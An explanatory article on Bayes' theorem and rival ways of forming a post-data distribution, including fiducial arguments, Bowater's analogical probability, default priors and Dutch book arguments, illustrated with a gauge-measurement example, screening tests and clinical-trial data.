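# Bayes' theorem and other ways to form a probability distribution after seeing data

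## What a post-data distribution is, and what is in dispute

A post-data distribution is a probability distribution that expresses what someone knows about an unknown quantity after seeing the data. The usual way to get one is Bayes' theorem, a formula that combines the data with a starting distribution, which expresses what the person believed beforehand. Many statisticians and philosophers regard this as the only sound way. Others, starting with the British statistician R. A. Fisher in 1930, have looked for ways that need no starting distribution. Some of them treat Bayes' theorem as one of several methods, to use where its conditions hold.

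The task arises whenever someone measures something imperfectly. Suppose a laboratory compares a machine part with a reference standard, using a gauge whose random error it understands well. The reading is 2.576 microns over the standard, and the customer asks how probable it is that the true excess lies between 1 and 3 microns. The laboratory knows how often each reading would occur for any given true excess, but the customer wants to know how probable a range of true excesses is, given the reading. In *The philosophy of statistics*, Lindley (2000), a leading Bayesian of the twentieth century, says that reasoning from a process to the data it will produce is fairly clear, and that the difficulty of the subject lies in reasoning from the data back to the process.

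### Definitions and a running example

The true excess, μ, is the *parameter*, a fixed but unknown number. The *sampling model* gives the probability of every possible reading for each value μ might have. Here the reading x follows a bell curve centred on μ with a standard deviation of 1 (the gauge's *standard error*). In symbols, x ~ N(μ, 1), where the second number is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The average of 100 observations, each with a standard deviation of 10, would behave the same way, so the example also applies to estimating a population mean from a sample.

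The *likelihood* is the model's formula with the observed 2.576 put in and μ allowed to vary. It is proportional to exp{−(2.576 − μ)²/2} and ranks values of μ by how well they would have predicted the reading. It is not yet a probability distribution over μ, because nothing so far assigns probabilities to μ.

Bayes' theorem fills that gap, at a price. For two events A and B it reads

P(A | B) = P(B | A) P(A) / P(B),

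where P(A | B) is the probability of A given B. For a parameter and data, Reid, in *Distributions for Parameters*, an overview chapter in a handbook on the rival schools, gives the version with densities:

π(μ | x) = f(x | μ) π(μ) / m(x).

Here f(x | μ) is the likelihood and π(μ) is the *prior*, a distribution over μ that expresses what one knew before seeing the data. The left-hand side is the *posterior*. The denominator m(x) is the numerator added up over all values of μ, so that the posterior totals one. Some critics have called conditional densities inadmissible and the theorem invalid for continuous quantities. *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (2026) replies that conditional densities exist whenever the joint density does, and that the theorem then holds.

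Bayes' theorem requires a prior. Suppose the laboratory's experience with such parts suggests that excesses cluster around zero with a standard deviation of 2, so the prior is N(0, 4). Multiplying the prior by the likelihood adds their exponents, giving −(2.576 − μ)²/2 − μ²/8, and completing the square gives another normal curve. Its variance is 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8, so its standard deviation is 0.89, and its mean is 0.8 × 2.576 = 2.06. The prior has moved the estimate a fifth of the way from 2.576 towards zero.

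Now suppose the laboratory has no such experience and uses a *flat prior*, which gives the same weight to every value from minus to plus infinity. Its total weight is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution, and statisticians call it *improper*. The formula still works, because the product is just the likelihood, and rescaling that to total one gives N(2.576, 1).

| Prior | Posterior | 95% credible interval | Probability that μ is between 1 and 3 | Probability that μ is below 0 |
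|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 4) | N(2.06, 0.8) | 0.31 to 3.81 | 0.74 | 0.011 |
| Flat | N(2.576, 1) | 0.62 to 4.54 | 0.61 | 0.005 |

So the customer hears either 74% or 61% from the same gauge and reading. A *credible interval* (third column) is a range that contains a stated share of the posterior probability.

A 95% *confidence interval* comes from a recipe that captures the true value in 95% of repeated measurements, whatever that value is. This capture rate is the recipe's *coverage*. The recipe here is "reading plus or minus 1.96". For a reading of 2.576 it gives 0.62 to 4.54, the same range as the flat prior's credible interval, but the 95% now describes the recipe over many uses. Reid likens it to a warranty from the statistician. The N(0, 4) prior's 95% credible intervals do not have 95% coverage for every true value. They would capture a true value of 0 about 97% of the time and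 a true value of 4 only about 88% of the time.

The example uses a reading of 2.576 because, if μ were exactly zero, a reading at least that far from zero in either direction would occur 1% of the time. That 1% is the *P value* of the hypothesis that μ is zero. It is a probability about readings, assuming the hypothesis is true. Lindley compares treating it as the probability of the hypothesis to the prosecutor's fallacy in law, which confuses the probability of the evidence given innocence with the probability of innocence given the evidence.

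### An identity and a policy

Two things go under the name of Bayes, and a good deal of the dispute turns on keeping them apart. Caticha and Giffin (2006), in *Updating Probabilities*, draw the line with unusual care. Before any reading arrives, a person with a prior and a sampling model has a joint distribution over pairs of parameter and reading. The product rule of probability lets one split this joint distribution in two ways:

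P_old(x, θ) = P_old(x) P_old(θ | x) = P_old(θ) P_old(x | θ),

where θ stands for any parameter. Divide by P_old(x) and Bayes' theorem drops out. Every term carries the label "old". The equation holds whatever the reading turns out to be, and it would hold if the gauge broke and no reading ever came. At this stage, Caticha and Giffin write, "there has been no updating".

Updating happens when an actual reading X comes in and the person adopts the old conditional probability as the new belief:

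P_new(θ) = P_old(θ | X).

Caticha's *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) use the name Bayes' rule for the added assumption that the new distribution is the old one conditioned on the observed value. They call this assumption extremely reasonable because it keeps whatever part of the old beliefs agrees with the observed value and discards the rest. They derive it from a principle of minimal updating, under which beliefs are revised only as far as the new data require, but concede that many other ways of revising would also be internally consistent and fit the new information.

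In the example, anyone who holds the N(0, 4) prior and the gauge's model must agree, before the measurement, that the distribution of μ conditional on a reading of 2.576 is N(2.06, 0.8). Denying this is an arithmetic error. Someone who agrees, sees 2.576 and then reports a different distribution has not made that error, but has declined the policy of reporting the conditional distribution after seeing the data. Whether they were entitled to decline it is open to argument.

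All sides accept Bayes' theorem itself. The philosopher Kyburg points out in *The Scope of Bayesian Reasoning* that even Fisher and his fellow founders of classical statistics, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, had no objection to using the theorem when its conditions were met.

### The two claims

Russell Bowater, an independent researcher in Mexico, makes the most explicit modern case for treating Bayes' theorem as optional. In *A very short guide to IOI*, Bowater (2021) aims for a probability distribution over the parameters that represents what one knows after seeing the data, and calls the Bayesian method "only one of a number of methods" for reaching it. The method will often be convenient, but its use depends on what Bowater calls Bayes' analogy, which treats a fixed unknown parameter as if a physical experiment had drawn it from the prior.

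Bowater (2023), in *The fiducial-Bayes fusion*, is more guarded and sets two minimum requirements for using the theorem. A person must be able to write down a prior that adequately represents what they knew before seeing the data, and must be satisfied that the known counter-examples to the theorem's use do not apply to the case in hand. Even when both are met, Bowater considers using the theorem something of a leap of faith. Bowater (2025), in *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference*, goes further and allows a person to accept a prior as a fair description of earlier knowledge but still decide, once the data are in, to reach the post-data distribution by another route.

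The opposing claim is that any sound post-data distribution has a prior behind it, whether or not its author acknowledges one. Lindley argues for this in five steps: statistics is the study of uncertainty; probability is the right measure of uncertainty; it applies to the data, given the parameter; it also applies to the parameter; so inference is a calculation within probability theory. As Lindley recognises, most objections are to the fourth step, assigning probabilities to the parameter. If someone accepts that step both before and after seeing the data, there is a joint distribution for the parameter and the data, and Bayes' theorem follows.

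Robert (2012), in *Comments on "Confidence distribution, the frequentist distribution estimator of a parameter"*, draws on the same conviction to object to distributions offered without a prior. He argues that if such a distribution matches a genuine Bayesian posterior, whoever offers it should openly choose and defend the prior, and that if it matches none, it is incoherent as a matter of probability theory.

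The running example shows that the two camps can arrive at the same distribution. In a *fiducial* argument, the kind Fisher introduced, the statistician keeps the known N(0, 1) distribution of the gauge's error unchanged after the reading and solves for μ. The result is N(2.576, 1), the same as the flat-prior posterior. Robert would ask the fiducial statistician to admit to using a flat prior, and Bowater would reply that there was none. Any post-data density can be divided by the likelihood and the quotient called a prior, but this is Bayes' theorem in reverse. Bowater sees no reason why someone who rejected the analogy in the forward direction should accept it in reverse.

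That reply is fair, since a quotient is not evidence that anyone ever believed it, but it does not resolve the other half of Robert's dilemma. For the gauge, the quotient is the same flat line whatever the reading. In most other models it changes with the data, so no single prior could have produced all the answers. Dawid (2020), in *Fiducial inference then and now*, credits Lindley with proving in 1958 that, for Fisher's original construction, fiducial and Bayesian answers agree only where the parameter shifts the distribution of the data along the line (possibly after a change of scale), and then only with a flat prior. Some post-data distributions therefore do not come from any prior. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether Bayesian updating is obligatory, and *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) still treats what makes Bayes' rule the "right" way to process information as a conceptually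 difficult question.

### From 1763 to the present

At the start of the eighteenth century Jacob Bernoulli had worked out the forward problem: given the chance p of success on each trial, how probable are m successes in n trials? Thomas Bayes, a clergyman and amateur mathematician, asked the reverse, and his essay appeared in 1763, two years after his death. Given m successes in n trials, how probable is it that p lies in a given range? Bayes modelled the unknown p on a ball thrown at random onto a square table, which makes every value equally likely beforehand, and obtained the density

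(n + 1)! / (m! (n − m)!) × pᵐ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ.

The general formula does not appear in Bayes's writings. According to Caticha's *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics*, Pierre-Simon Laplace was the first to state it explicitly. Giffin's *Maximum Entropy* (2008) recounts that Laplace rediscovered the inverse solution, at first giving every possible cause equal weight. Laplace later allowed unequal weights but still recommended equal weights for someone ignorant of the causes.

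That recommendation proved to be the weak point, because equal weight on p is not equal weight on p². The probability that p is below one half is 1/2 with equal weight on p, but 1/4 with equal weight on p², and someone ignorant of p is surely ignorant of p² as well. In 1930 Fisher wrote that inverse probability had seemed "fundamentally false and devoid of foundation" to a succession of sound writers. The same paper introduced the fiducial argument, which was meant to produce a probability distribution for the parameter from the data and the model alone.

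Neyman's confidence intervals followed in 1937, offering a guarantee about the procedure instead of a probability for the parameter. In 1958, the year of Lindley's proof, David Cox suggested combining the confidence intervals at every level into a single *confidence distribution*. The fiducial argument fared badly in these decades. L. J. Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian theory, called it an attempt to make "the Bayesian omelet without breaking the Bayesian eggs", and Dawid records that it almost completely disappeared.

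It has since come back. A series of conferences on Bayesian, fiducial and frequentist statistics began in 2014 (*frequentist* methods, such as confidence intervals, rest on performance over repeated samples). NISS's *Bayesian, Fiducial and Frequentist Conference 2025* (2025) describes the community's purpose as building bridges between foundations. Bathke and Xie (2026), in *BFF community meets in Salzburg for 10th Anniversary Conference*, report that around 70 established statisticians attended the tenth meeting that July, along with younger researchers.

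### Statisticians who want no distribution

A third group thinks the whole goal is mistaken and would report only intervals or P values. The choice of approach can affect the conclusion drawn from a clinical trial, as in a case study that Reid (2022) uses in a lecture also titled *Distributions for parameters*. The ANDROMEDA trial compared two strategies for treating septic shock, with 212 patients on each. On the new strategy 74 patients died, and on the old one 92 died. After adjustment, the estimated hazard ratio, roughly the death rate under the new strategy relative to the old, was 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.02 and a P value of 0.06. The trial's abstract reported that the new strategy did not reduce mortality. A Bayesian re-analysis put the probability that it was beneficial between 0.94 and 0.99, depending on the prior. Reid summarized the original analysis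 as "no benefit" and the re-analysis as "new therapy is better".

A strict frequentist has a principled reason to resist the re-analysis. The parameter is a fixed number, so there is nothing for a distribution to describe. Robert, who is not a frequentist, agrees that a distribution on a fixed parameter makes no sense from that standpoint. Others object that such probabilities are subjective, and that science should keep subjectivity to a minimum. Reid and Cox worry that ranges with a high stated probability but poor coverage will mislead people who use them repeatedly. Reid also warns that the non-Bayesian distributions are not "real" probability distributions, because they do not obey the rules of probability. One cannot in general take a joint distribution for several parameters and sum out the unwanted ones, as one can with a posterior.

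Bowater answers with the example of a weather forecaster who is asked for the chance of more than a centimetre of rain tomorrow and gives a P value instead. The audience would demand a probability, and Bowater thinks scientists generally want one too. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to post-data distributions, because a forecast can be checked against the next day's rainfall and a forecaster builds up a record over many days, whereas the true value of a parameter is seldom learned. Still, readers given only a confidence interval often treat it as a credible interval anyway, a confusion that Lindley calls frequent among practitioners. Bowater thinks much of the hostility to post-data distributions is really hostility to priors, because people assume that a distribution requires a subjective prior, object to the prior, and persuade themselves that they don't want the distribution.

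## When a prior justifies using Bayes' theorem

Nobody disputes Bayes' theorem when a known random process produced the unknown quantity. Suppose that 1% of a population has a disease and that a clinic tests someone picked at random. The test detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Among 10,000 such people about 100 have the disease, and 90 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 495 test positive too. A positive result therefore comes from a sick person 90 times in 585, or about 15% of the time. The theorem gives the same answer, with 0.01 as the prior:

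P(disease | positive) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.154.

The 15% is a frequency that anyone could check by following up the people who test positive. Cox (1958), who was not a Bayesian, reported in *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* that there was general agreement on using the theorem when a random procedure with known prior probabilities has selected the population under study. In all other cases he kept prior information about the parameter of interest out of the inference, because using information that is not itself statistical would mean giving up the frequency theory of probability.

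The agreement holds only when the prior describes the draw that actually took place. A patient who comes to the clinic with symptoms is not a random member of the population. If one in five such patients has the disease, the same positive result gives an 82% probability of disease, and a doctor who started from 1% would be using the correct formula with the wrong prior. In the gauge example, if the part came at random from a large bin in which the true excesses follow N(0, 4), then 74% of the parts that read 2.576 have a true excess between 1 and 3 microns, and the flat prior's 61% is wrong. If the part is one of a kind, it was not drawn from a bin, so the agreement does not cover it.

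Efron (2013), in *A 250-Year Argument*, describes a physicist who learned from a sonogram that she was having twin boys and asked how likely they were to be identical. Her doctor had said that a third of twin births are identical. Identical twins are always the same sex and fraternal twins are half the time, so the sonogram doubles the odds on identical twins from 1:2 to 1:1, and Efron answered 50%. The prior here is the doctor's figure, which presumably rested on a lot of census data. "Bayes rule wouldn't be controversial if we always had genuine priors," Efron writes. In an earlier talk to physicists, *Bayesians, Frequentists, and Physicists*, Efron remarks that always using the rule, rather than just using it, makes someone a Bayesian.

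Thomas Bayes's own example also starts with a real random draw. Someone throws a ball at random onto a square table and marks where it stops. A second person, who cannot see the table, learns only how many of n further balls stop to the left of the mark. The position of the first ball fixes p, the chance that a later ball stops on its left. If three out of ten do, Bayes's formula gives a probability of 0.89 that the first ball lies in the left half of the table. Using the formula here is as uncontroversial as in the screening test. Now suppose that p is the proportion of patients whom a new drug would cure, and that three of the first ten recover. The arithmetic is the same, but no random draw like the first throw determined p.

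### Treating a fixed parameter as if someone had drawn it

Bowater (2022), in *Physical, subjective and analogical probability*, tries to say exactly what such an "as if" involves. A *physical probability* belongs to an experiment whose outcomes are equally likely by physical symmetry, such as drawing a ball from an urn, and equals the share of outcomes in which the event happens. Rain tomorrow has no such symmetry. To give it a probability, one imagines an urn in which the share of red balls can vary, and raises that share until one's confidence in drawing red is as similar as possible to one's confidence in rain. In symbols,

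P(E) = the value of λ that maximises S(E, R(λ)),

where R(λ) is the event of drawing red when a share λ of the balls is red, and S is the similarity between the two feelings of confidence. S need not be a number. A person only has to be able to say which of two urns is the better match. Bowater calls the result an *analogical probability*, and any probability for a fixed but unknown parameter is of this kind.

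An analyst drawing from an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls gives red a probability of 0.5. The analyst may also choose 0.5 for an urn of 100 red and blue balls in unknown proportions, but drawing red from this urn feels much less like drawing red from the first. Bowater therefore grades distributions by *strength*. A distribution is strong if the events to which it gives probability λ all feel much like drawing red from an urn with a share λ of red balls. The uniform distribution for the output of a well-designed random number generator is strong. A doctor's distribution for the extra survival time from an untested drug is weak, because the survival time depends on biology that the doctor only partly understands.

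Bayes' theorem relies on the formula P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A). For a ball drawn from an urn, the formula follows from counting. If we learn that the ball has an even number, the probability that it is red is the proportion of even-numbered balls that are red. Bowater sees no reason why confidence found by matching should obey the formula once A has happened, since a person could make a fresh comparison instead. In Caticha and Giffin's terms, he rejects the policy of updating by the old conditional probability but does not dispute the identity. Many authors argue that axioms of rational behaviour, or the threat of losing money on bets, make the policy compulsory. Bowater replies that accepting their axioms in every case takes as much intuition as accepting the theorem directly.

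For a parameter that nobody drew at random, using Bayes' theorem requires Bayes' analogy, and a person has to judge in each case whether the analogy is a good one. Bowater's slogan for this is "no analogy, no method". The natural test is to compare the person's confidence, before seeing the data, that the parameter lies in a given region with the confidence they would have if the parameter were about to be drawn at random from the prior. In the gauge example, the N(0, 4) prior puts 68% of its probability within 2 microns of zero. A laboratory with records of 500 parts from the same machine may well find this close to drawing a red ball from an urn with 68 red balls in 100. An engineer with only a hunch could write down the same prior and would get the same posterior, but the analogy would be much weaker.

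Passing this test satisfies Bowater's demand for an adequate prior, but not the demand that no known counter-example applies. Even meeting both demands is not enough for Bowater, because the prior, however good, is still a judgement and so falls short of one describing an experiment that really set the parameter's value.

Two of Lindley's results are the counterexamples. One is Lindley's paradox, in which Bayes' theorem can make a hypothesis almost certain even though a large sample fits it badly. The other is his 1958 result on the mismatch between fiducial and Bayesian answers. Bowater accepts the answer in Lindley's paradox if a physical experiment drew the parameter from the prior, but considers it completely inappropriate in most other practical situations. Without such a draw, using the theorem takes a leap of faith, because it is hard to state exactly when it is safe.

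A Bayesian will find this strange, because if someone's uncertainty about μ matches their uncertainty about a draw from N(0, 4) in every respect, nothing seems to justify different answers in the two cases. The best reply is that the two never match completely. When a machine really draws from N(0, 4), that distribution is a fact about the machine, so even a very odd reading gives no reason to revise it, but such a reading can make a prior based on judgement look foolish. This difference is real, but it is more a reason for caution about particular priors than for general doubt about the theorem.

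The requirement about counter-examples has a weakness, because a case counts as a counter-example only for someone who already has a reason to reject the Bayesian answer. Critics of the fiducial argument take Lindley's 1958 result, that fiducial and Bayesian answers can differ, as evidence against that argument. Bowater assumes the fiducial answer was sound, and so takes the same result as evidence against the general use of Bayes' theorem. A neutral reader cannot tell from the result alone which method to give up.

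### Dropping the analogy once the data are in

Bowater (2025) allows a person to accept a prior without using Bayes' theorem if they drop the analogy after seeing the data. They can then use another analogy, such as the fiducial one. Keeping the original analogy "active" leads to Bayes' theorem. In Bowater's view, dropping the analogy does not mean that making it was a mistake.

People might choose whichever method gives the answer they want. Suppose the laboratory can either use Bayes' theorem with its N(0, 4) prior or switch to the fiducial distribution, which is N(x, 1) for a reading of x, and a customer hopes that the true excess is between 1 and 3 microns.

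| Reading | Probability of 1 to 3 microns, analogy kept | Probability of 1 to 3 microns, analogy dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 2.576 | 0.74 | 0.61 |

A laboratory that wanted to please its customer would drop the analogy at a reading of 1.0 and keep it at 2.576. If it also had a second customer who hoped that the excess lay outside the range, then at 2.576 it would tell the first customer that the chance of being inside is 74% and the second that the chance of being outside is 39%, which add up to 113%.

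Bowater's other rules do stand in the way of this. Bowater requires every analogy to agree with a stable assessment of the background information. Only someone who knew little or nothing about the parameter can use the simple fiducial argument, and in the 2021 guide Bowater says it is normally blocked for anyone who can write down an adequate prior. The laboratory therefore cannot claim to know a good deal about its parts at one reading and nothing at another. Another rule, against combining incompatible analogies, excludes a set of analogies that is equivalent to a second set but leads to different conclusions.

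The rule is usable in clear cases, where prior knowledge settles the method and one could write down the choice before taking the measurement. It is harder to apply when someone has a rough prior and could defend either method, and Bowater does not require them to choose in advance.

It is also not always clear in advance where an analogy will stop holding. Bowater argues that Bayes' analogy may work for a small sample but reach a "breaking point" as the sample grows. Although sample size is usually known beforehand, Bowater gives no figure for the breaking point and identifies it by looking at the answers the theorem produces. Bowater also rejects judging methods by their long-run performance, because it averages over cases unlike the one at hand. Rejecting it removes the check most likely to expose someone who switches methods for convenience.

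People can have legitimate reasons to doubt a prior after seeing the data. Suppose the gauge reads 9 microns. Under the N(0, 4) prior, readings should have a standard deviation of √5, or 2.24, so this one is four standard deviations from zero. Bayes' theorem gives N(7.2, 0.8), so a prior that now looks doubtful has moved the estimate 1.8 microns towards zero. Many people would want to abandon that prior.

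A Bayesian can arrange for this beforehand by using a prior such as the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with much fatter tails than the normal. A Cauchy prior with the same middle half as N(0, 4) would move the estimate by only about 0.2 microns. If the laboratory always believed that an occasional part is wildly off, the normal curve described its prior knowledge poorly, and the Cauchy prior handles the surprise by a rule fixed in advance. When people can foresee the kind of surprise, this seems better than Bowater's permission to drop the analogy. For surprises nobody foresaw, that permission is close to what careful Bayesians already do when they go back and change the model.

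### Running the theorem backwards

The reverse calculation mentioned earlier recovers a prior from any post-data distribution:

implied prior ∝ post-data density / likelihood.

Three people who see the reading of 2.576 might report three different distributions.

| Reported distribution for μ | Implied prior |
|---|---|
| N(2.576, 1) | Flat |
| N(2.4, 0.5) | N(2.22, 1) |
| N(2.576, 1.5) | A weight that grows without limit away from 2.576 |

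The person who reports N(2.4, 0.5) has in effect added a second gauge reading of 2.22, and a customer is entitled to ask where it came from. The person who reports N(2.576, 1.5) may only have widened the curve out of caution. The implied weight is proportional to exp{(μ − 2.576)²/6}, which is smallest at the reading, so nobody could have held it as a prior before knowing the reading.

Bowater also argues, in the 2022 paper, that the same distribution can have strong or weak support depending on the reasoning behind it. A person who knows almost nothing about μ might write down a very wide prior centred on zero. The centre could just as well have been 50, so the claim that μ is equally likely to be above or below zero is hardly like the claim that a ball drawn from a half-red urn is equally likely to be red or not. If the person justifies N(2.576, 1) as the approximate result of updating such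 a prior, that distribution is weakly supported too. But if they justify it from the gauge's error, whose distribution they know well, Bowater rates it almost as highly as a physical probability.

Bowater also denies that widening a prior makes it express ignorance. However wide the prior, it still treats the unknown value like a draw from a population whose composition is completely known. In the gauge example, a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1,000 microns gives a 99% probability that the part is more than 10 microns off, which no engineer would believe. For Bowater, someone who knows nothing is like a person facing an urn of unknown contents, and no single prior describes that situation.

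Bayesians answer that an implied prior can be revealing even if nobody believed it. Whoever reports N(2.576, 1) will act on this reading exactly as someone with a flat prior would. Suppose an earlier inspection removes every part more than 5 microns over the standard, and the gauge then reads 4.5. The fiducial answer, N(4.5, 1), puts a probability of 31% on excesses above 5 microns, which the laboratory knows to be impossible. Dividing this distribution by the likelihood exposes the fault, because the implied prior gives full weight to values that the inspection has ruled out. This check works however the laboratory arrived at its answer.

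Bowater would reject the 31% too, because a laboratory that knows about the inspection is not ignorant and so may not use the simple fiducial argument. He and Robert therefore disagree only about people who know next to nothing, where Robert wants the flat prior defended and Bowater denies that there was one. Running the theorem backwards is a good way to find knowledge that someone has left out, but it is poor evidence that they started from a prior.

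### When nobody has a usable prior

Scientists like to work on new questions, where they have little experience from which to build a prior. Martin (2025), in *No-prior Bayes reIMagined*, quotes Efron's judgement that "the use of Bayes theorem in the absence of prior information" is the most important unresolved problem in statistical inference. The practice is still common. Efron, then editing a journal of applied statistics, guessed that about a quarter of its papers used Bayes' theorem and that most of these did not begin with genuine prior information. These papers used *default priors*, which come from a formal rule.

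Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist, found a rule that avoids the trouble with Laplace's equal weights, which give different answers for p and p². Jeffreys' prior is proportional to the square root of the *Fisher information*, which measures how well the data can be expected to separate neighbouring values of the parameter. For a chance p it is

π(p) ∝ p^(−1/2) (1 − p)^(−1/2),

a U-shaped curve that rises steeply near 0 and 1. Whether one applies Jeffreys' rule to p or to p², the probability that p is below a quarter comes out as one third. For the gauge, which is equally precise everywhere, Jeffreys' rule gives the flat prior.

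A consistent rule for choosing a prior does not supply the missing knowledge. Suppose the doctor had given no figure, and Efron had put a default prior on the share of twin births that are identical. Laplace's prior and Jeffreys' prior are both symmetric about one half, so under either prior, identical and fraternal twins start out equally likely, and the sonogram raises the probability of identical twins to 2/3. (Efron gives 61.4% and 58.6%, but these figures average over the prior for the share without first updating it on the sonogram.) This 2/3 is not the frequency of anything, whereas the 1/2 calculated from the doctor's figure is how often same-sex twins are identical, if the doctor was right.

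The Canadian statistician Donald Fraser objected, in a remark Martin quotes, that Bayes's formula "does not create real probabilities from hypothetical probabilities". Elsewhere Fraser asks how anyone could make up a missing premise of a theorem and still claim its conclusion. Martin agrees that something is lost when the prior is a default rather than a genuine one. The posterior is then no longer the one coherent update of earlier beliefs, because there were no beliefs to update, so it needs some other support. Martin looks for that support in reliability, meaning that the method should only rarely give a high probability to something false.

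*Objective Bayesians*, who favour default priors, have a similar reply. Efron says they restrict themselves to priors with reasonable frequentist properties. *A 250-Year Argument* gives an example in which 22 students took two tests, and the correlation between their scores was 0.498. Neyman's 90% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from 0.164 to 0.717, and Bayes' theorem with Jeffreys' prior gives a 90% credible interval from 0.164 to 0.718. In this example, readers can use practically the same numbers whether they want a probability or guaranteed coverage.

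This is a good defence of the interval, but the reason to believe the result is now its performance over repeated samples, and the theorem is just a convenient way to calculate it. Fraser's complaint still holds against anyone who claims the authority of the theorem for a made-up prior, but it has much less force against someone who claims only good coverage. Some defenders of default priors claim even less, at least for problems such as comparing models of different sizes, where no rule seems clearly best. They want statisticians to agree on standard priors as a convention. That makes results comparable, but a customer who asks how probable it is that a part is within tolerance learns only what the standard procedure gives.

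A prior that performs well in one problem may perform badly in another. Efron warns especially against using seemingly uninformative priors when there are many parameters. With a flat prior on each of several unknown means, the best estimate of each mean is its own observed value. Charles Stein and Willard James showed in the early 1960s that, for three or more means, an estimator that pulls all the estimates towards a common point has a smaller expected total squared error, whatever the true values are.

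Efron illustrates this with the batting averages of 18 baseball players over their first 45 turns at bat in 1970. As predictions of the players' averages for the rest of the season, these early averages had 3.5 times the total squared error of the James–Stein estimates. A prior that treats the players' unknown true averages as draws from one normal population, whose spread is learned from the data, gives almost the same improvement. The other 17 players' results then provide information about the population each player comes from, much as the disease rate does in the screening test.

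## Whether rationality requires Bayes' theorem

Defenders of default priors often resort to arguing that these priors perform well, but many Bayesians go much further and say that anyone whose post-data probabilities do not come from a prior by Bayes' theorem is irrational. They argue that such probabilities lead to choices that are bad by the person's own standards. If they are right, there is little point in examining fiducial distributions or any other rival in detail. Their best-known argument is about betting.

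### Betting odds and the rules of probability

In *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962), L. J. Savage measures a person's probability for an event by the odds they would just be willing to offer on it. Probability can also be measured by prices, which are easier to work with than odds. Someone whose probability for rain is 0.6 regards 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, meaning they would either buy or sell the ticket at that price.

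A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss, and prices are *coherent* if they don't allow one. Nau (1981), in *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability*, considers a bookmaker who sets a price of 0.6 on each of two events that cannot both happen. A gambler sells the bookmaker a ticket on each event that pays 1 if the event happens. The gambler collects 1.20 and pays out at most 1, so he gains at least 0.20. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the idea goes back to a passing remark by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti turned it into a theorem.

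The theorem also covers conditional probabilities, through bets that are refunded if a condition fails. Suppose a bookmaker prices a bet on rain at 0.5, a bet on both rain and a cancelled match at 0.4, and a bet on a cancelled match *if it rains* at 0.4, with a refund if it stays dry. The third price should be 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and a gambler can profit from the mistake.

| Gambler's bet | Rain, match cancelled | Rain, match played | Dry |
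|---|---|---|---|
| Sells a ticket on rain with cancellation for 0.40 | −0.60 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Buys a ticket on cancellation if it rains for 0.40 | +0.60 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Buys a ticket that pays 0.40 if it rains, for 0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Total | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

Nau proves the general result that, for any finite set of outcomes, prices are coherent exactly when some probability distribution reproduces all of them, leaving aside conditions with probability zero. To keep prices coherent, a bookmaker must therefore follow the rules for adding probabilities and for dividing them to get conditional ones.

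The argument assumes that a person will name a single price for each event and be willing to buy or sell at that price. A cautious person might instead pay at most 0.5 for a ticket on rain and sell it for no less than 0.7, and so have a range of probabilities. Savage admits that the concept has "serious defects". He compares the odds someone would offer to the price at which they would sell their car, since both are vague and people are tempted to be dishonest about them. He defends the concept by arguing that economics can't do without prices either.

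### Planning to change one's mind

Every bet in the table takes place before anyone knows whether it will rain. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that the probability axioms therefore do not determine how people should change their beliefs over time. The axioms fix today's price for a bet on cancellation that is off if it stays dry, but not tomorrow's price for a bet on cancellation once it has started to rain. Caticha and Giffin identify the same gap between the identity and the policy. Philosophers call the policy *conditionalisation*.

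David Lewis found a betting argument that an agent's probability for H after learning E should equal its earlier probability for H given E, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. For example, an agent might give E a probability of 0.5, and H a probability of 0.6 given E, but plan to give H a probability of only 0.4 after learning E. A gambler who knows the plan offers three bets, each at a price the agent considers fair at the time.

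| Agent's bet | E and H | E but not H | Not E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now: buys a ticket on H for 0.60, called off unless E | +0.40 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Now: buys a ticket that pays 0.20 if E, for 0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| After learning E: sells a ticket on H for 0.40 | −0.60 | +0.40 | no bet |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The agent buys at 0.60 and sells the same ticket back at 0.40, losing 0.20 if E is true. The small bet on E makes the agent lose the same amount whether E is true or false. The gambler cannot exploit an agent this way if the agent plans to hold a probability of exactly 0.6 after learning E.

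The gambler can guarantee a loss for the agent only if the agent has a plan and the gambler knows it in advance. If the agent has no plan and might settle on a probability of 0.7 instead, a gambler who sold the first ticket would have to pay 0.70 to buy it back. *Dutch book arguments and consistency* concedes that someone who picks a new probability only after learning the evidence is not vulnerable to a Dutch book, however they pick it.

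Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, distinguishes how a person actually responds to evidence from how they plan or are disposed to respond. The betting argument is directly about plans and dispositions. Pettigrew also notes that the standard version assumes the plan allows only one response to each piece of evidence, which is an odd requirement for Bayesians to impose, since they let people choose almost any prior.

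In Pettigrew's example, a meteorologist gives a hurricane a 60% chance of hitting Panama City, 20% Pensacola, 15% Mobile and 5% Biloxi. If she learns that it hit Florida, conditionalisation raises Panama City to 75%. Suppose her rule instead allows either 70% or 80%, and allows the same two values for Mobile if she learns that the hurricane hit outside Florida. No set of bets can guarantee her a loss under this rule, because 75% is the average of 70% and 80%. A gambler could not distinguish her from someone who conditionalised on both the news and a private clue.

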